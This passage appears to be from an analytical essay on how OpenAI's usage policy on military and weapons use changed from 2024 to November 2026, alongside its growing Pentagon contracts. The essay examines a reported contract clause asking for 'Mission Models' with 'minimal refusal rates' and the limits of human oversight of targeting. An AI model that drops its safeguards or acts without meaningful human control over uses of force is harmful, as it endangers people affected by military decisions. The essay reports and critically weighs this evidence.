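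The protest's turnout is a poor measure of anger about the military clause. Holly Elmore, the lead organiser for Pause AI, wrote in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she had planned a general protest against OpenAI about a month and a half ahead, and added reversing the policy change as its "small ask" when the news broke. One participant, Mikhail Samin, accused her of misleading people, and she admitted an error in her press release. The publicity called for OpenAI to end its relationship with the Pentagon, but the part VentureBeat quoted did not explain what the work was. Many readers would have imagined something closer to combat than to repairing open-source software.

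Elmore's broader complaint was about who controls the rules. She asked VentureBeat what the point of such policies was "if they don't actually restrict OpenAI from doing anything they want", and called for outside regulation. Usage policies restrict customers and were never meant to bind the company, but people outside OpenAI had treated the military clause as a promise about the company's own conduct. OpenAI could withdraw it in an afternoon without anyone else's approval.

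## Did defence work follow, and what became of the rule?

Defence work followed the deletion, and over two years it moved much closer to combat. In October 2024 OpenAI's ideas for national security work included translation and logistics. By the end of February 2026 it had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI kept the weapons clause and widened it in 2025, but for the Pentagon the clause probably matters less now than a contract that the public has mostly not seen.

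### Translation, logistics and drones

Nine months after the deletion, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a firm that helps government agencies buy from private companies, in the hope of winning Pentagon work. A week later, on 24 October 2024, OpenAI published a statement on national security that suggested scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising and the study of civilian harm as possible work. OpenAI also said that two of its teams vetted every proposal, and that its policies still prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. All the suggested uses were clearly allowed under the January 2024 text.

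On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and the American weapons maker Anduril announced a partnership to improve systems that protect US and allied troops from drones. The press release, reprinted in ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), said the work would help these systems "detect, assess and respond to" aerial threats in real time. Stone and Jain reported for Reuters that such systems intercept drones in the air, and that the companies would train AI models on Anduril's data about drone threats. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) described the deal as OpenAI's biggest move into defence up to then.

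The January 2024 text banned developing or using weapons and destroying property, with no exception for self-defence. An interceptor destroys drones, so on a strict reading OpenAI was helping to develop a weapon, especially as it was adapting its models for this use. OpenAI could answer that its models would spot and assess the threat while another part of the system fired, and that shooting down an unmanned drone injures nobody. That is a decent moral argument, but it relies on the narrow idea of a weapon that Lucy Suchman had criticised that January. The announcements describe plans, so they don't show how close the models would come to the decision to fire.

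### The $200 million pilot

The Pentagon became a direct customer in June 2025. According to its award notice, the agreement has a value of $200 million and an estimated completion date of July 2026. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million of this at the start. OpenAI was to build prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In its own announcement, OpenAI emphasised transforming the Pentagon's administrative operations.

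OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon is broader than that. It became public in September 2026, in more than 400 pages of documents on the Pentagon's deals with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". They would also refine their models for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, and they would advise it on its AI strategy.

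Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms called for engineers to build systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". She may be right, but the quoted passages don't establish this. An "autonomous system" could be a cargo drone, and the government redacted its descriptions of the work it later added to the contracts. The papers do show that OpenAI had agreed to work on combat as well as administrative tasks, though it had played down the combat work in its announcement.

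### The policy in 2025

OpenAI changed its usage policies twice in 2025. On 29 January, according to the changelog, it edited the universal rules "to clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". Nothing suggests that this edit changed the weapons clause, but the lack of a mention in the changelog is weak evidence, because the changelog also omitted the removal of the "military and warfare" ban in January 2024.

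OpenAI made much bigger changes in the version of 29 October 2025, which banned "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The word "procurement" settles one question that the January 2024 text left open, because an order for artillery shells now clearly breaks the rule. A ban on "terrorism or violence" replaced the words on injuring others.

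OpenAI also banned use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". This partly reversed the January 2024 change, because harmless military work was no longer automatically allowed. If equipping an army counts as a national security purpose, a supply officer now needed OpenAI's approval to use ChatGPT for help ordering boots. OpenAI publicised this change no more than the earlier one, describing the new version in its changelog only as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services".

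The same version added national security to the list of areas in which users may not automate high-stakes decisions without human review. In a letter to Amnesty International dated 12 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its policies had "long prohibited" automating such decisions "in sensitive domains like national security", but by then the policy had named national security for about six and a half months. Neither the January 2024 examples nor the older ones, which Rivera and colleagues copied, had included it.

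These were only examples, and the military clause also ruled out automated military decisions until OpenAI deleted it, so the statement is defensible as a description of the general rule. But it would give Amnesty the false impression that OpenAI had explicitly restricted this use for years.

### ChatGPT for three million people

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced its largest military deployment by number of potential users. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform, which 3 million civilian and military staff use. This version was for unclassified work. Most of the listed uses were office tasks far removed from the use of force, such as summarising policy documents, drafting contracts and writing compliance checklists, though the list also included "planning" and "mission support".

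The Pentagon wanted the technology to be available for "all lawful uses", which Albergotti took to mean that OpenAI could not impose restrictions of its own. OpenAI accepted these terms but kept ChatGPT's standard guardrails, so the model could still refuse some requests, whereas Google and xAI had removed some of their guardrails. Albergotti also thought that ChatGPT's lack of clearance for top secret work would rule out many military uses.

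This is the first clear conflict between OpenAI's defence work and its rule. The public policy bans using ChatGPT to procure weapons, yet OpenAI advertised drafting procurement documents as one of its uses to a department that lawfully buys more weapons than any other customer in the world. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether it had approved something that its policy forbids to everyone else, or whether the policy still applied and a contract officer could use ChatGPT to buy trucks but not missiles.

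### Classified networks

The barrier Albergotti described lasted less than three weeks, until OpenAI signed an amended agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February 2026. Anthropic had just refused a similar deal because the Pentagon would not accept contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI said it had secured such limits anyway. The next day, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) listed three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI quoted there is weaker. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The prohibition does not apply where none of these requires it.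 OpenAI wrote that later changes to the law would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood at the time. But in the passage it quoted, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons carries a date.

Besides the agreement's wording, OpenAI relied on running the models only in the cloud, keeping control of its safety filters and involving security-cleared staff. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device, which the agreement doesn't allow. That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but a model in a data centre can rank targets before anyone launches a weapon. None of the published limits forbids this if an officer makes the choice. The January 2024 text left it unclear whether target ranking was allowed. Under the contract, the Pentagon may do it wherever it is lawful, unless OpenAI's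 filters block the request.

After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons". The restriction covers personal data bought from companies. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This would presumably exclude the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose interest in ChatGPT had prompted The Intercept's questions in 2023. The amendment did not address weapons or targeting.

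Several lawyers and former officials were unconvinced. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, a former Pentagon official objected that the word "intentionally" would let the military call any spying an accident. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract contained the assurance about intelligence agencies. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, reached a similar view and said only releasing the contract would clear things up.

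The papers released in September settled little of this, because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight". They do show that OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations. OpenAI had presented these engineers as a safeguard, but the contract also has them help the military use the system. Someone with both jobs may find it awkward to tell a commander to stop.

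By May 2026 such terms were common. The Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with OpenAI and other companies, using the phrase "lawful operational use". DW reported seven companies in total, while The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* listed eight, including Oracle.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. If a contract allows everything lawful, such refusals are one of the few limits left, which is why one clause in the papers attracted so much attention. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes a version of the 2025 prototype contract, numbered P00003, under which OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models". The contract defines these as models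 "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI denied agreeing to this. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had proposed the language in a draft, that OpenAI had rejected it, and that the signed contract did not contain it.

The Pentagon's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that confirmation. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft, promised to find out how it had been released, and stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase was not in "any active" contract. This is narrower than OpenAI's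 denial because it leaves open the possibility that the phrase was in a contract that has since been replaced.

Some evidence contradicts the denials. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, nobody had marked the document as a draft, and a separate paper shows both sides agreeing to P00003 on 6 February. But a draft and a final text can share a number, so that agreement doesn't prove which wording OpenAI accepted. The later version of 27 February has the same heading, but the text beneath it is blacked out. The papers establish that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but whether OpenAI agreed to supply one will remain unproven until somebody publishes the signed P00003.

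Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer who had criticised the 2024 change, said that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". That is possible, but the clause doesn't specify which refusals the Pentagon wanted to remove. Removing some could be reasonable, since a model that refuses every request that mentions explosives would be useless even to an army's safety inspectors.

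### The principles of July 2026

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with national security and law enforcement agencies. OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles cover the company's existing Pentagon work, and that David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run the process.

OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without "appropriate human judgment and accountability", and uses that evade the law or oversight, including help with war crimes. It does not rule out offensive military operations, arguing that the same capability can be offensive or defensive depending on its purpose. Targeting is also "not categorically disallowed", but OpenAI scrutinises it more closely, considering how near the system is to the use of force and whether people can really control it.

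This is a different kind of rule from the one OpenAI kept in 2024. OpenAI's statement that January, quoted in The Washington Times, ruled out harming people, communications surveillance and developing weapons. The principles have no general ban on harming people or developing weapons, and their surveillance ban covers only domestic mass surveillance. OpenAI now writes that decisions about force belong to democratic governments that act within the law. It acknowledges "an evolution in our approach", which is fair, though the change on harm is better described as a reversal.

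The principles improve on the 2024 text in one way. The earlier text did not address the risk that an officer might approve every target on a list without thinking. OpenAI now warns that reviewers may defer to a system or lack time to check it, and says human judgment must be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal".

Even so, people need not approve each strike. They may instead decide beforehand what type of target a system can engage, where and for how long. Many people would call a weapon that picks its own targets within such limits autonomous. OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its February red line against directing autonomous weapons. They are compatible in that a contract can be stricter than a general policy, but a partner whose contract lacks that red line could ask for more. OpenAI expects individual decisions to build up into a kind of "case law", which it promises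 to share with the company but not with the public.

### The policy since November 2026

OpenAI incorporated the principles into its usage policies in a version that took effect on 20 November 2026. The weapons clause has the same wording as in 2025. The approval requirement now covers law enforcement as well as national security and intelligence, and the rule on human review now covers high-stakes actions as well as decisions.

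A new paragraph in the policy says that OpenAI may grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions". An exception goes further than an approval because it permits something that the policy otherwise bans. A military that wants to summarise reports needs only OpenAI's approval, since nothing else in the policy forbids summaries. OpenAI considers the partner, the use and the safeguards, and each exception applies only to that partner and use.

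It seems more likely than not that OpenAI can waive the weapons clause, but the text does not settle the question because it never lists the "certain restrictions". National security is the example given, and the weapons clause is not among the requirements that every such customer must still meet. Those are human judgment over high-stakes decisions, "including the use of force", and the bans on mass domestic surveillance and on evading the law. It would also be odd to regulate the use of force if no approved customer could use the models for it. However, the word "certain" implies that some restrictions are fixed, and the weapons clause would be an obvious candidate.

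The table applies the November 2026 text to the same five military tasks as before, for a customer without an exception.

| Task | From 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Procurement paperwork | Needs approval; the weapons clause forbids it if the purchase is of weapons |
| Finding flaws in open-source software | Needs approval if the purpose is national security |
| Summarising intelligence | Needs approval, for civilian agencies too |
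| Ranking targets | Needs approval and human review; unclear whether the weapons clause forbids it |
| Writing missile guidance code | The weapons clause forbids it |

None of this necessarily changes anything for the Pentagon. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) states that existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions in them. "All lawful purposes" is about as broad as a permission can be, and armies may lawfully build and fire weapons. When Amnesty asked about military uses, OpenAI's reply in May listed the red lines and the ban on illegal activity but did not mention the weapons clause. Unless the unpublished parts of the contract bring that clause back in, it restricts private individuals who build weapons more than it restricts the Pentagon.
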